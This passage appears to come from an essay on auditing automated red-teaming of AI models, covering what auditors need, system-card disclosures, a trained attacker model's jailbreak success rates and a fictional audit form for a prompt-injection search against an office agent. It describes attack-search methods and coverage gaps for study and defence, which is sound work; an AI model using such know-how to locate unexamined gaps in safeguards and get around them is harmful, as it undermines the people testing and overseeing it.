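An outside auditor needs more than a success rate to carry out these checks. To draw tests without a reward, the auditor needs access to the attacker, including its instructions, sampling settings and filters. To test recovery, the auditor needs permission to run the attacker on an altered copy of the target. The auditor also needs records of every attempt, including refused and discarded ones, and the exact version of the target with its safeguards. Ahmad and colleagues warn that tests of an early version may provide little information about the system that people eventually use.

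Developers have good reasons not to publish working attacks. Counts by category reveal much less, but attackers can learn from a list of exclusions where nobody has looked. A developer could give the auditor the full list and delay publishing the most serious gaps until it has tested them.

System cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a model, already include some of this information. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's method, gives about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, 2,300 sessions and roughly 30 scored kinds of behaviour for each model. It also lists what the investigator can do, such as simulating tool results and restarting a conversation. These details give a useful outline of the encoding. They also show that each scenario gets about two sessions, so a failure that appeared in 10% of sessions with one scenario would have about a 19% chance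 of appearing at least once in that scenario's sessions.

In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls one test of online influence campaigns inconclusive because the test seems too easy for current models and measures their effect on simulated people. Another Anthropic card reports prompt-injection results separately for coding, computer use and web browsing, which helps readers see which settings the attacks covered.

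OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, new searches by its latest internal attackers, and difficult requests from real use and human testers. Old jailbreaks show whether a repair still works, and requests from real use can reveal failures that an attacker model would miss. OpenAI reports that its trained attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of a fixed set of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. This is strong evidence that GPT-Red is the better attacker within those scenarios, but it does not measure failures outside them.

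Record-keeping rules, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, would only partly help auditors. Theodoro points out that even a tamper-proof log can be incomplete. A complete log would still contain only the tests the search ran, so the developer has to describe separately what the search excluded.

Gaikwad proposes a standard requirement that safety benchmarks state which languages, legal systems and uses they leave out. Drug trials have had similar gaps. From 1977 until it changed its guidelines in 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, so the evidence on doses and side effects came mostly from men.

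### A report form

The form below describes a fictional audit of a prompt-injection search against an office agent. It lists attacks the search could not generate separately from attacks it tried without success, because a reader could otherwise mistake both for evidence of safety.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Target | Office agent, release of 3 November, with all its safeguards on |
| Encoding | 40 techniques, three places for the text and eight goals, or 960 codes; a model writes one English message of up to 300 words for each |
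| Search | Five runs of 2,000 tests with different random seeds; fixed rules check the agent's actions |
| Draws without reward | 2,000 codes gave 1,820 tests, and the attacker refused the other 180; 61% of the tests claimed some kind of authority |
| Known failures | Of 50, the encoding could express 33 fully and 6 in a changed form |
| Single edits | The agent's action changed after 9 of 200 rewordings and 58 of 200 changes of technique |
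| Planted failures | The five runs together recovered 14 of 20 (70%, with a 95% interval of 48% to 85%); a single run recovered nine on average |
| Planted failures missed | Four needed techniques that made up less than 0.3% of the draws, and two needed tests that the encoding could not express |
| Second search | Human testers found 18 failure classes and the program 24, with 12 in common; the estimated total is 36, probably too low because both used only English text |
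| Judge | People rechecked 100 reported failures and 100 passes, and disagreed with five and three of them |
| Could not express | Instructions split between two sources (four known failures), other languages (three), images or audio (two), attacks spread over several days (two) |
| Claims not supported | Any claim that the agent resists the attacks in the row above |
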